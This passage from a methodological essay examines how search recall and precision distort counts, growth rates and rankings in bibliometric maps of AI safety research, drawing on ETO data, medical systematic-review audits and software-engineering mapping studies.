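Scores varied more between reviews than between models. Reviews with vague criteria are harder to screen than those with clear criteria, and a better model does little to change that. AI safety is probably one of the harder cases, since ETO's readers agreed on only 75% of articles. The gaze study is therefore a better guide than otto-SR to how well models would screen papers for a map of AI safety. Its seven model runs found between 66% and 84% of the eligible papers. A single expert and a team of trained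 assistants both found 82–83%, so the better models did about as well as people. The expert also made the final decisions on eligibility, which may have inflated the expert's score.

The results also depend on how researchers set up the model. GPT-5.4 found 83% of the eligible papers when it received them in files of about 100, but only 67% when it received all 1,131 at once. Instructing a model to keep doubtful papers doesn't help with eligible papers that it classes as clearly ineligible. Figalová and colleagues gave their models this instruction, and every run still missed at least 16% of the eligible papers.

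Longer instructions can reduce recall. In the test of 515 sets of instructions, telling the model more about the review improved its overall score but made it miss more relevant papers. That supports Silva and Oduro's decision to save their long instructions for the second pass.

A second model can find papers the first one missed, as well as check its decisions. When Figalová and colleagues kept every paper that either GPT-5.4 run had kept, recall rose from 83% to 87%, and they had about 50 more papers to read. Combining two different models should raise recall more than combining two runs of the same one. Silva and Oduro used Gemma only to test a sample, but they could have run it on the whole corpus and sent every paper that either model kept to the second pass.

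## How missed and wrongly included papers change counts, growth and rankings

Missing relevant papers makes a count too low, and letting in irrelevant ones makes it too high. The relevant papers that a search finds are a share of the true total (its recall) and also a share of everything it returned (its precision), so

true count × recall = count found × precision

count found = true count × recall ÷ precision

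The invented corpus in the first section had 200 relevant papers, and a search with 40% recall and 80% precision returned 200 × 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 100 papers. If recall and precision had both been 50%, the search would have returned 200 papers, which matches the true total, but half of them would have been irrelevant. A believable total is therefore weak evidence that a map contains the right papers.

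### Small shares and small error rates

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 papers in a corpus, or 2%, are about safety. A search with 80% recall that wrongly admits 2% of the other papers would find 160 of the safety papers and 196 irrelevant ones. The resulting map would include 356 papers, or 3.6% of the corpus, and 55% of them would be irrelevant.

If 30% of the corpus were about safety, the same search would find 2,400 relevant papers and include 140 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 94%. Precision therefore depends partly on how common relevant papers are, so a figure measured on a test set full of them doesn't apply to a corpus where they are scarce. A search with these error rates overstates safety's share of the corpus when the true share is below about 9% and understates it when the true share is higher.

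The true share can be recovered if both error rates are known. The share that a search reports is made up of relevant papers found and irrelevant papers admitted:

reported share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Here the false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant papers that the search wrongly admits. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

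In the example, (3.56% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 2%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the share of relevant papers the search finds and the share of irrelevant papers it wrongly includes were both measured on papers like those in the corpus.

### The 2% figure

In 2024 the news site Semafor reported that AI safety made up "only 2%" of AI research, using data that ETO shared exclusively with it. Semafor wrote that there seemed to be more talk about safety than hard data, and that the figures raised questions about public and private priorities. It also noted that ETO's definition went beyond existential risk and that companies don't publish all their safety work.

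ETO warns that its classifier sometimes produces false positives, but doesn't say how often. For its test articles, it reports a precision of 73.1%, a recall of 79.8%, and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 76.3% for the relevant articles. It also reports that the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant articles is 82.5%. Together, these scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were relevant and that the classifier wrongly included about 13% of the irrelevant ones.

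Putting the test articles' 13% false-positive rate into the correction gives a true share of minus 17%, which is impossible. Staff had gathered the test articles because they might concern safety, so even the irrelevant ones were close to the topic. The classifier can reject a typical AI article, such as one about crop yields, much more easily. If irrelevant articles close to the topic make up 4% of AI research and the classifier never wrongly admits anything else, its false-positive rate across all AI articles is 13% of 4%, or about 0.5%.

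Nobody has published the real rate. The table shows how much depends on it, assuming a reported share of exactly 2% and a recall of 79.8%.

| False-positive rate | True share of AI research | Articles counted as safety that really are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 25% |

Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors in 2017–2021, but only 1% of Chinese research. If the classifier labelled 1% of Chinese AI papers as safety, it can't have wrongly included more than about 1% of them. If its false-positive rate is similar for other countries, the true share worldwide is at least 1.3%. Recall is probably below 79.8%, which could raise the upper end of the range to about 3%. So safety is a small part of published AI research, by ETO's definition, even after allowing for wrongly included and missed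 papers. This doesn't show that 2% is too little, because nobody has said what share would be enough.

The contrast between the two countries also holds up. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the true shares would be about 5.7% for the United States and 0.6% for China, so the real gap would be wider than reported. False positives would make up about a tenth of the American papers counted as safety research but half of the Chinese ones. The true shares could be equal only if recall were about nine times lower for Chinese papers, which is hard to believe because the articles are all in English and one classifier labelled them by the same rules.

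### Growth

An error that stays the same from year to year mostly cancels out of a growth rate. An error that changes does not:

reported growth = true growth × (later recall ÷ earlier recall) × (earlier precision ÷ later precision)

Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers to 4,000 while its vocabulary moves away from a fixed list of search terms, so that recall falls from 80% to 50%. The search finds 800 papers in the first year and 2,000 in the last, so the field appears to have grown 2.5-fold when it grew fourfold. The error would not be visible in the search results.

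False positives can also make safety research appear to grow when it hasn't. If a country published 5,000 AI articles in 2019 and 50,000 in 2024, none of them about safety, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would count 25 safety articles in 2019 and 250 in 2024, an increase of 900%.

Both problems matter for ETO's growth figures by country. The table has the five countries with the most safety articles in ETO's latest edition.

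| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |

India's 1,481% growth starts from a very small base. If its output grew at a steady rate, the total implies about 65 articles in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024. Missing or wrongly including a few dozen papers in 2019 would change the percentage enormously, and false positives rise with a country's AI research as a whole. Indian safety articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American ones. The gap could mean that some of the Indian articles don't belong in the count, or just that most are too new to have been cited much. It is safe to conclude that India publishes far more safety research than it did, but the 1,481% figure is too uncertain to repeat.

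The American figure has a different weakness. ETO credits an article to a country only if the data include an author's organisation there, but articles without that information still count in the world total. Such gaps are probably more common in American work. Schoeberl and colleagues found that 35% of arXiv papers had no known country, compared with 13% of papers from leading AI conferences. On arXiv, 25% of papers had an American affiliation and 9% a Chinese one, so a shift towards arXiv would hide more American research than Chinese research.

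Suppose that ETO's sources recorded a country for 80% of American safety articles from 2019 but only 50% of those from 2024. American growth would then be about 170%, not the recorded 66%. China's 365% would still be much higher. The relative completeness of the two countries' data would have to change 2.8-fold over that period to erase the difference, so it is fairly safe to conclude that China grew faster, even though the American percentage is unreliable.

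Changes between editions are less trustworthy than growth measured within a single edition, because ETO has revised its affiliation data. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% in ETO's first edition to 21% in the latest, while China's stayed at 12%.

Conference data are stronger evidence of rapid growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 tracker of three machine learning conferences, found that safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The language model labelled only 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety, so it can't have wrongly included more than that, and the same error rate would barely affect the 2026 figure. Its false-positive rate may have risen, since many more papers now discuss language models without being about safety, but it would need to have reached several per cent to matter. True growth could be as low as tenfold only if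 recall in 2019 was less than half of recall in 2026.

### Rankings

Suppose three countries have 1,000, 900 and 500 relevant papers. A search with 60% recall for each country finds 600, 540 and 300, so the order and the shares stay the same. If recall is 75% for the second country and still 60% for the others, the search finds 675 of the second country's papers, and that country ranks first. The same arithmetic applies to universities, companies and research topics.

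Even if a search misses papers at the same rate in every category, chance can distort the counts for small categories. If recall is 50% and a topic has ten relevant papers, the search will usually find between two and eight. A uniform false-positive rate also changes rankings, because it adds the most papers to the countries that publish the most AI research overall.

A ranking is therefore less reliable where the gaps between entries are small. In ETO's table, Germany is 5% ahead of the United Kingdom. If recall were 80% for German articles and 76% for British ones, the United Kingdom would actually be ahead. The United States is 75% ahead of China, so reversing their order would take a much larger difference in recall. Missing Chinese-language journals might create a difference that large, as discussed earlier, but ordinary differences in how authors word their abstracts would not.

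Schoeberl and colleagues tested whether rankings depend on the search method by calculating country shares for each of their four ways of finding AI papers in the same corpus.

| Method | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44% | 14% | 13% |
| Field labels | 41% | 14% | 13% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 38% | 16% | 14% |
| Citation clusters | 35% | 15% | 13% |

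All four methods rank the countries in the same order, even though they agreed on only 12% of the papers that any of them found. But China's lead over the United States varies from 2.7 to 3.4 times depending on the method, partly because the keyword list included Chinese terms while the classifier could read only English.

*Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (Liu, Shapira and Yue, 2021) compared its own search for AI papers with three published ones, using the same set of Web of Science journal articles from 2010 to May 2020. The searches found between 13,310 articles, using the single phrase "artificial intelligence", and 532,314, using a long list of terms from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a 40-fold difference. The paper's own search found 337,174.

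Many of the articles found with the WIPO list came from the terms "logistic regression", "fuzzy logic" and "hidden Markov model". Together the three terms brought in 195,477 articles, only about 2% of which were in the database's AI category. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method in medicine, so a country that does a lot of medical research would move up a ranking built on that list. Only 46% of the WIPO results also appeared in the results of Liu and colleagues, but the team compared sizes and overlaps without ranking countries under each search, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the rankings would change.

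Their own method could also miss papers unevenly. They automatically rejected a candidate term if their ten core terms found 30% or less of the articles it returned. That rule removed "computer vision" (29%), "speech recognition" (20%) and "face recognition" (16%), all established parts of AI. Adding the database's whole AI category recovered some of this work, but papers in journals outside that category had to match a different term. If one country's AI research focuses more on vision than another's, the rule lowers its count more.

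Liu and colleagues' ranking has the same weaknesses as ETO's. For 1991 to May 2020, it puts China first with 118,000 articles, the United States second with 99,400 and Britain a distant third. The next seven countries all have between 16,500 and 21,500, so modest differences in recall could change their order. China leads the United States by 19% here and about threefold in Schoeberl and colleagues' data. The two studies cover different years, and the second also used a corpus that included Chinese journals, so the choice of corpus may affect this comparison more than the choice of query.

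Huang, Notten and Rasters (2011), in *Nanoscience and Technology Publications and Patents*, ran several published nanotechnology search strategies on papers from 2006. Four of the strategies gave very similar top-ten lists of countries, institutions and subject areas. AI safety rankings are likely to depend more on the query, because the field is harder to search. A great many nanotechnology papers contain a word beginning with "nano", and AI safety has no equivalent.

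### Who works with whom

Search errors can also affect findings about relationships between researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. They scored each paper from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety) by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. They scored each author the same way across all of that author's papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

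They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors focused exclusively on one field, but that can't be right. Co-authors share their paper's score, so a pure safety author can never have a pure ethics co-author, and a calculation that included only pure authors would have given 100%.

According to the other published figures, safety researchers kept 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers kept 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, were within a field. The figures match exactly if every author belongs to one of two groups, so the calculation almost certainly placed each mixed author in the field they leaned towards. The result would then show that most collaborations are between people who lean the same way, which is a weaker claim than the paper's.

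Roytburg and Miller tested whether the separation could be due to chance by comparing it with two sets of 1,000 random versions. One set kept the network and shuffled the authors' labels. The other kept the labels and each author's number of collaborators but randomised who the collaborators were. The real separation was significantly greater than in either set (p < 0.01), so neither the sizes of the groups nor a few very prolific authors explain it.

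Neither test accounts for co-authors getting their labels partly from the same paper. Suppose that everyone has written three papers, half of all papers are about safety, and people choose co-authors without regard to topic. If two people have written a safety paper together, each has a 3 in 4 chance of leaning towards safety, because only one of their other two papers needs to be about safety. The two will lean the same way 62.5% of the time (¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼), while shuffled labels would give 50%. A fairer test would shuffle the scores among papers and then recalculate the authors' labels. Some separation would probably remain, because the real figure is well above 62.5%.

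The finding is also robust to missed papers. If the search missed papers at random, it would lose collaborations within and between the two fields at about the same rate. To bring the true figure down to 50%, the search would have to have missed about 80% of the collaborations between the fields and none of those within them. The keyword step is unlikely to have done that, because a paper that uses both vocabularies has two chances to match. The language model is a bigger worry, because it was instructed to drop papers only loosely related to either field, and some bridging papers may look that way.

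Random mistakes in sorting authors would make the two fields look less separate than they are. If 5% of authors were randomly put in the wrong field, a true figure of 91% would be measured as 83%. A systematic mistake would be more serious. For instance, the keyword lists assign "interpretability" and "transparency" to different fields, although Roytburg and Miller themselves say both concern the difficulty of understanding what a model does. Some of the measured divide may therefore reflect different vocabulary.

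Their claims about the fragility of the links between the fields are weaker. They found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure was 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the general shape of co-authorship networks rather than the divide. The difference is statistically significant but too small to support a strong claim. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were that close, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

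Co-authorship data also can't show why researchers in the two fields mostly keep apart. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways of handling the tension between the fields: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Any of the first three could produce a network in which few people co-author papers across the divide.

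## What medicine and software engineering found when they audited their searches

The few recall figures for maps of AI safety research come from test papers that the maps' makers chose. Medical researchers have better evidence about their searches, which they have been collecting for more than thirty years. They have a strong reason to collect it, because a systematic review often pools the results of many studies into one estimate that may lead doctors to change a treatment. Software engineers adopted systematic reviews from medicine in 2004 and have also checked how well they work. They have less evidence, but it is more relevant to AI safety, because software engineering also lacks a subject vocabulary as well established as medicine's.

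### Trials that MEDLINE searches missed

MEDLINE is the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical journal articles. *Identifying relevant studies for systematic reviews* (Dickersin, Scherer and Lefebvre, 1994) tested how many randomised trials on eyes and vision a MEDLINE search would find. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance.

They ran a broad search for trials published in 1988 and then went through 66 journals by hand, including 14 that MEDLINE didn't cover. They used the words and subject terms attached to the trials they had found to write a second, wider search. When a report didn't make clear whether patients had been assigned at random, they wrote to its authors. This produced a reference set of 236 trials.

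| Search | References returned | Trials among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 219 | 105 | 48% | 44% |
| Second | 1,520 | 193 | 13% | 82% |

Nearly half of the first search's results were useful, but that proportion did not show that the search had missed 131 trials. The second search found 88 more trials and required reading about 15 extra references for each one.

The 82% is somewhat inflated. Dickersin and colleagues took terms for the second search from trials they then used to measure its recall, and 32 trials seem to have entered the reference set only because that search found them. Without those 32, its recall would be about 79%. To address the first problem, they ran the same search on articles published in 1989 in the four journals that published the most vision trials, and it found 54 of 61 trials (88%).

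The team also combined their result with those of similar studies from other areas of medicine. On average, a MEDLINE search found 51% of all known trials, with a range from 17% to 82%. The average rose to 77% when the reference set contained only trials in journals that MEDLINE covered. Many of the missing trials were therefore outside the database, which at the time included about 3,700 of some 16,000 medical journals. But searches also missed, on average, nearly a quarter of the trials in the journals it did cover.

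The searcher's skill made a large difference. *A comparison of results of empirical studies of supplementary search techniques* summarises a study by Adams and colleagues in which a standard MEDLINE search found 18% of the trials, a skilled searcher found 52%, and people reading through the journals found 94%.

These figures are old. *Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews* cites later work showing that trials became easier to find in MEDLINE after 1994. In *Room for improvement*, Sampson and McGowan worried that reviewers who still believed the old figures would accept poor recall as normal. There is little reason to apply the 51% to a medical search today, and even less to apply it to AI safety.

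### Subject terms and ready-made queries

Medicine's main protection against varied wording is a controlled list of subject terms called Medical Subject Headings, or MeSH. Indexers working for the National Library of Medicine attach these terms to MEDLINE articles. If an author writes "high blood pressure" throughout, the indexer can still tag the paper "Hypertension", and anyone searching for that tag will find it. The terms form a hierarchy, so a search for "Eye Diseases" can also retrieve papers tagged only "Glaucoma". Each term also has a list of synonyms, which searchers can use to search titles and abstracts.

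Searching by index term works only if a suitable term exists and indexers use it. Dickersin and colleagues blamed inadequate indexing for most of the trials that MEDLINE held but searches missed. MeSH had no suitable term for randomisation until 1978, and it added "Randomized Controlled Trials" in 1990, two years after the vision trials came out. Indexers also applied the terms unevenly, and some papers gave them too little information. The team had to write to the authors to confirm that 25 of the 236 vision trials were randomised, and could not classify another 37 articles.

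AI research has nothing like MeSH, and arXiv's categories are far too broad to do the same job. A similar list of subject terms would help with older work, because an indexer could give "wireheading", "reward tampering" and "specification gaming" the same tag. It would help much less with the newest work, which makes up most of the field. MeSH took decades to add a term for randomised trials, whereas "scheming" became a common research topic within about two years.

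Medical searchers also share tested blocks of search terms. Cochrane's block for finding randomised trials is called the Highly Sensitive Search Strategy. Reviewers join it with AND to terms for a particular disease or treatment. Librarians call such blocks search filters, although they are part of the query and don't screen the results afterwards. Zhang, Ajiferuke and Sampson (2006), in *Optimizing search strategies to identify randomized controlled trials in MEDLINE*, show how to validate one. They repeated the subject searches of 61 Cochrane reviews with each of six versions of the block, and calculated how many of each review's trials each version found.

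A block like this can work for any disease because people who run randomised trials describe their method in similar words. Safety papers share much less wording, as the abstract of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* showed, so a single block for the whole field would probably fail. Separate blocks for topics such as adversarial examples or reward hacking are more realistic. If somebody published them along with their measured recall, the next team wouldn't have to write its own list of search terms from memory.

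### Errors in published queries

Even with these tools, medical reviewers often make mistakes in their searches. Sampson and McGowan (2006), in *Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency*, had two librarians check the MEDLINE queries of 63 Cochrane reviews for 11 kinds of error. They found at least one error in 90.5% of the queries and an error that could lower recall in 82.5%. The most common error was a missing MeSH term (44.4%), and 19% of the queries misused operators such as AND and OR.

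*Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* (Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés, 2019) found similar results in 137 reviews in PubMed. In 92.7% of them the search had an error, and in 78.1% it had one that lowers recall. Over half left out synonyms, and almost half left out variants of a word, such as its plural. Some mistakes came from not knowing how PubMed works. An asterisk after the root of a word finds every word that begins with that root, but not inside double quotation marks, where PubMed looks only for the exact text. Six reviews put the asterisk there, presumably to cover the variants.

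Schoones (2020), one of the reviewers whose work they had criticised, objected in *Redundancy of terms is not an error but plays a positive role* that nobody can tell in advance which term will find a crucial paper, so including overlapping terms is sensible. Salvador-Olivan, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2020), in *Response to "Redundancy of terms is not an error"*, agreed that this is useful while planning a search but said they had judged the final published version. The dispute affects only the 92.7% figure, because they had already listed redundant terms among the errors that don't lower recall.

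Neither audit counted the relevant papers that each query missed. Omitting a synonym loses no papers if every paper that uses it also contains another of the query's terms. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues corrected some of the faulty queries and recorded how many more results PubMed returned, but the extra results may be irrelevant. On the other hand, both audits had to leave out reviews that described their search too vaguely to check, and the teams that wrote those reviews were probably no more careful than the rest.

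Sampson, McGowan and colleagues then worked on preventing the errors. Their report *PRESS* (2008), short for Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies, and *An evidence-based practice guideline for the peer review of electronic search strategies* (2009) set out a procedure in which a second searcher reviews a query before the team relies on it. The reviewer checks whether the query fits the research question, whether AND and OR are used correctly, and whether subject terms, synonyms or spellings are missing. According to Salvador-Oliván and colleagues, studies have linked librarians' involvement to better queries and fewer errors, though careful teams may be more likely to ask a librarian.

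This safeguard would transfer easily to maps of AI safety. A second reader might well have questioned Juric and colleagues' requirement that papers on value alignment contain the word "ethics". The hardest part of writing a safety query is supplying the vocabulary, so the best reviewer may be someone from robotics or statistics rather than a librarian. They would notice missing terms that a person from an alignment team would not.

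### How many databases are enough

Medical guidelines tell reviewers to search several databases. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues, 2017) measured how much each database contributes. Bramer, a hospital librarian in Rotterdam, had kept the full results of every search he ran there since May 2013. Once 58 of the resulting reviews had been published, the team checked which databases had returned each of the 1,746 included papers that the searches had found.

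| Databases searched | Recall, all reviews together | Lowest recall in any one review | Results to read per included paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embase | 85.9% | 45.8% | 57 |
| MEDLINE | 78.8% | 50.0% | 41 |
| Web of Science | 68.1% | 13.2% | 41 |
| Google Scholar (first 200 results at most) | 34.4% | 8.3% | 17 |
| Embase and MEDLINE | 92.8% | 66.7% | 62 |
| All four | 98.3% | 78.9% | 73 |

Coverage varied a lot between reviews. Embase, a commercial database with many European journals, found 86% of the papers overall but less than half for one review. About one paper in six was found in only one database.

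A search can also miss a paper that is in the database, which is why Bramer and colleagues counted the papers that searches retrieved, not the papers that databases held. *An assessment of the efficacy of searching in biomedical databases beyond MEDLINE* gives both counts for one review, on closing hospital wards to stop outbreaks. MEDLINE contained 93 of the 97 papers that the review included (96%), but the search there found 80 (82%).

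The 98.3% recall is measured only against papers that Bramer's searches found. The 58 reviews also included 84 papers from other sources, such as reference lists. Counting those as well, the four databases found 1,716 of 1,830 papers, or 94%, and the total still omits relevant papers that nobody found. Dickersin and colleagues' test was stricter because their team had read the journals.

Bramer and colleagues also estimated that about 60% of published reviews don't reach 95% recall. They checked which databases 200 recent reviews had used and applied the success rates from their own data. The estimate assumes that other teams write queries as well as an experienced librarian does, which the error audits make doubtful. It also ignores papers that those teams found by checking references, which would raise their actual recall.

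Combining databases carries over to AI safety, but the recall figures don't, because each medical database covers a large, stable set of journals, while safety research also appears on forums and company websites. The table's last column shows that medical reviewers screened 73 results for every paper they kept, a precision of 1.4%, while Juric and colleagues tuned the queries for their map of AI safety to 90%. Review questions are narrower than a query can express, so the precision of their searches has to be lower. Still, medical reviewers treat reading irrelevant abstracts as a normal part of achieving high recall, and with language models that reading now takes very little effort.

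### A review that searches could not supply

Searches work best for clinical questions. *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence* (Greenhalgh and Peacock, 2005) traces how six researchers first came across each of the 495 sources cited in the final report of their review, which examined how new ways of organising services spread through healthcare. The review drew on 13 research traditions, each with its own ideas.

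Only 30% of the sources came from the searches planned at the start, which covered 15 databases and 32 journals read by hand. Another 51% came from following references and citations, and 24% from what the researchers already knew or heard from colleagues. These shares total 105%, presumably because some sources came by more than one route. Five sources turned up by chance, including a major systematic review that somebody passed to one of the researchers in a coffee queue.

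The methods also took very different amounts of time. Searching databases took a librarian about two weeks, or 40 minutes for each source the review used. Reading through journals took a month and produced 24 papers, or nine hours for each one. Following citations forward from selected papers took about a day and produced a useful paper every 15 minutes.

The audit recorded how the team found each source, so its 30% figure does not measure the recall of database searches. A better search might have found some of the sources that came from reference lists. The planned searches probably also found some of the papers whose reference lists the team followed. Nobody knows how many relevant sources every method missed.

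Even so, a map of AI safety is more like this review than like a review of eye trials. Safety research comes from machine learning, security, philosophy, law and the social sciences, which don't share a vocabulary. For clinical reviews, Greenhalgh and Peacock cite evidence that searching 26 databases beyond the standard four added only 2.4% more trials. Their own experience suggests that a broad subject needs different ways of finding papers, and that adding similar databases won't replace them.

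### Repeating a published search

If a published search can't be repeated, nobody can test its recall against a new reference set or rerun it two years later to measure growth. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, tried to repeat the 453 database searches described in 100 medical reviews, which were picked at random from those MEDLINE indexed in November 2021.

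The team got within 10% of the original number of results for 47 of the searches, or 10.4%. They could fully repeat the searches of only one review. But they counted every search they couldn't compare as a failure. Some reviews gave no usable query, some gave no number of results, and for 142 searches the team had to use expert judgement, often to guess which website the reviewers had used to reach the database. The team could fairly compare only 88 searches, and 53% of those came within 10%. Of the rest, six differed from the original by more than 1,000%. Even searches that returned a similar number of results may not have found the same papers.

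Other estimates vary because researchers used different tests. Koffel and Rethlefsen (2016), in *Reproducibility of Search Strategies Is Poor in Systematic Reviews*, found that 13% of 272 reviews from 2012 gave a reproducible query for every database. *A meta-review of transparency and reproducibility-related reporting practices in published meta-analyses* puts the figure at 37 of 99 for clinical psychology, and *The case of the disappearing librarians* reports 78% of 209 reviews. All three judged searches from their descriptions, while Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues used the harder test of running them.

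Medicine's answer is a reporting checklist, which Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) published as *PRISMA-S*. The 2024 audit used six of its items:

- the name of each database and the platform used to search it
- whether the team searched several databases at once
- the full query, exactly as they ran it
- any limits, such as language or year
- the date of each search
- the number of records it returned

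Only 22 of the 453 searches met all six. That can't show whether the checklist works, because nearly all the reviews came out in the same year as the checklist. Software engineers have their own guidelines, *SEGRESS*, which Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen wrote after several studies criticised reporting in their field.

All six items would apply unchanged to maps of AI safety, and some maps would fail. Roytburg and Miller printed only part of their keyword list, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh seem to have left out one of their limits. Maps that use a language model also need to report the exact model and instructions, since a later version can label the same abstracts differently.

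### Two maps of the same subject

Audits of reviews can't directly show how reliable a literature map is, but comparing two independent maps of the same topic can. A Swedish team and a team from Brazil and the United States happened to map research on testing software product lines without knowing about each other. *On the Reliability of Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, 2013) compares the two maps. Members of both teams took part and worked out why their own map lacked each paper found only in the other.

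The Swedish map had 64 papers and the Brazilian–American one had 45, but only 33 were in both. Seven of the 12 papers found only in the smaller map were outside the Swedish team's limits because they appeared after 2008 or had not gone through peer review. The table shows the rest.

| | Only in the Swedish map | Only in the Brazilian–American map |
|---|---|---|
| The other team's search missed it | 21 | 4 |
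| The other team found it and rejected it | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 5 |

Together the maps contain 69 papers that both teams could have included (33 + 31 + 5). The Swedish search found 65 of them, or 94%. The Brazilian–American search found 48, or 70%, and the team kept 38 of those. Both recall figures are upper estimates, because the 69 exclude papers that neither team found.

Six of the 21 papers missed by the Brazilian–American search were in databases the team had used, and Wohlin and colleagues think those papers probably used different words from the query. The other 15 weren't in those databases, although 12 were available online as PDFs. The Swedish team had found such papers by following citations. The Brazilian–American team's first query was broad and returned too many results and too few relevant ones. They replaced it with 18 queries built around nine specific research questions,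 which may have lowered their recall.

The two teams also disagreed about papers they had both found. Of the 44 that at least one team accepted, one team rejected 11, or 25%. Both teams were specialists judging full texts on a subject much narrower than AI safety. Some of the disagreement was over the definition of testing, because only one team counted checking code without running it. The teams also classified many of the shared papers differently, so two maps can disagree about a field's main topics even where they contain the same papers.

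An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *How reliable are systematic reviews in empirical software engineering?* (2010), MacDonell, Shepperd and colleagues split into two teams that independently carried out the same review, on whether models for estimating software projects work as well when they use data from other companies. The teams reached similar findings, and the researchers concluded that the method was reliable in their case. But they were experts on a narrow subject and had agreed on one research question in advance. Wohlin and colleagues remark that if reviews had been unreliable even under these conditions, it would be hard to trust them on broader topics.

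The two results are consistent. Teams tend to find the same answer when they share a precise question, but can end up with quite different papers when they share only a subject. The published maps of AI safety don't even share a definition of their subject.

### When missed studies change the conclusion

One objection to all these audits is that missed studies seldom matter. If a search finds 80% of the trials and the other 20% had similar results, the conclusion is the same. Bramer and colleagues cite two studies that found one database sufficient because searching others had no effect on the outcome. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* also assumes that the few studies lost by a shorter search would not have changed the reviews' findings much, but it acknowledges that this is uncertain and that it did not test the assumption.

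Royle and Waugh (2005), in *A simplified search strategy for identifying randomised controlled trials for systematic reviews*, tested a short search that covered Cochrane's register of trials and any record in MEDLINE or Embase that contained a variant of the word "random". They listed the trials in published Cochrane reviews that this search missed, then recalculated the reviews' pooled results without them.

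How much a pooled result changes in such a test follows from simple arithmetic. In the simplest kind of pooling, the result is an average in which large trials carry more weight, so

error = missed share of the weight × (result of the found trials − result of the missed trials)

Suppose the trials a search found show that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and the trials it missed show 4 points. If the missed trials carry 5% of the total weight, the error is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points, and no doctor would act differently. If the search missed one large trial that carries 40% of the weight, the error is 2.4 points and the true figure is 7.6. The objection is right about small trials missed by chance, but wrong when a missed trial is large or when trials are hard to find because of their results. Dickersin and colleagues note that researchers may leave a study unpublished for reasons related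 to its findings, and no search of journals would correct for that.

The same equation applies to a map that reports each topic's share of a field. The weight becomes the share of relevant papers that the search missed, and the results become the topic's share of the found papers and its share of the missed ones. If a search misses half the field, and a topic makes up 20% of the papers found and 40% of those missed, the error is 0.5 × (20 − 40) = −10 percentage points, so the map reports 20% when the true share is 30%.

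Both parts of the equation are likely to be larger for a map of AI safety than for a medical review. Medical searches often miss trials because an indexer overlooked a tag or an abstract was vague, which usually has little to do with whether the drug worked. Keyword searches miss safety papers because of their vocabulary, which varies by topic. So even if medicine showed that missed studies rarely change its conclusions, mapmakers could not rely on that.

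Missed papers distort totals even more. A medical review can estimate a drug's effect well from half the trials, but a map's total falls in proportion to the share of relevant papers its search misses.

A single missing paper can't change a topic's share of a map by much, because each paper counts once, whereas one large trial can shift a pooled estimate. This doesn't hold for very small categories. Another 20 papers on control would barely change Silva and Oduro's total but would raise their count for control from 2 to 22. The nearest medical equivalent is a review that reports finding no trials of a treatment, which a single missed trial can overturn.

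Map makers could run Royle and Waugh's test on their own results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, for example, added 117 candidate papers to their search by following citations, and could rank the eight risks with and without the papers they kept from those 117. If the order changed, their ranking would depend on how they searched. An unchanged order would be some evidence that the ranking is robust to missing papers, but only the kinds of paper that can be found by following citations.

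## Following citations to find what keywords miss

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found their 117 extra candidates by citation chasing, which doesn't depend on wording. It starts from papers already known to be relevant, called seed papers, and collects the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. Software engineers call it snowballing.

Following citations can find papers that contain none of a query's terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* each failed to match at least three of the five published queries compared earlier. Both cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which matched all five, so a list of the papers that cite it includes both.

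### The procedure

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh followed the procedure that Wohlin set out in *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies and a Replication* (2014):

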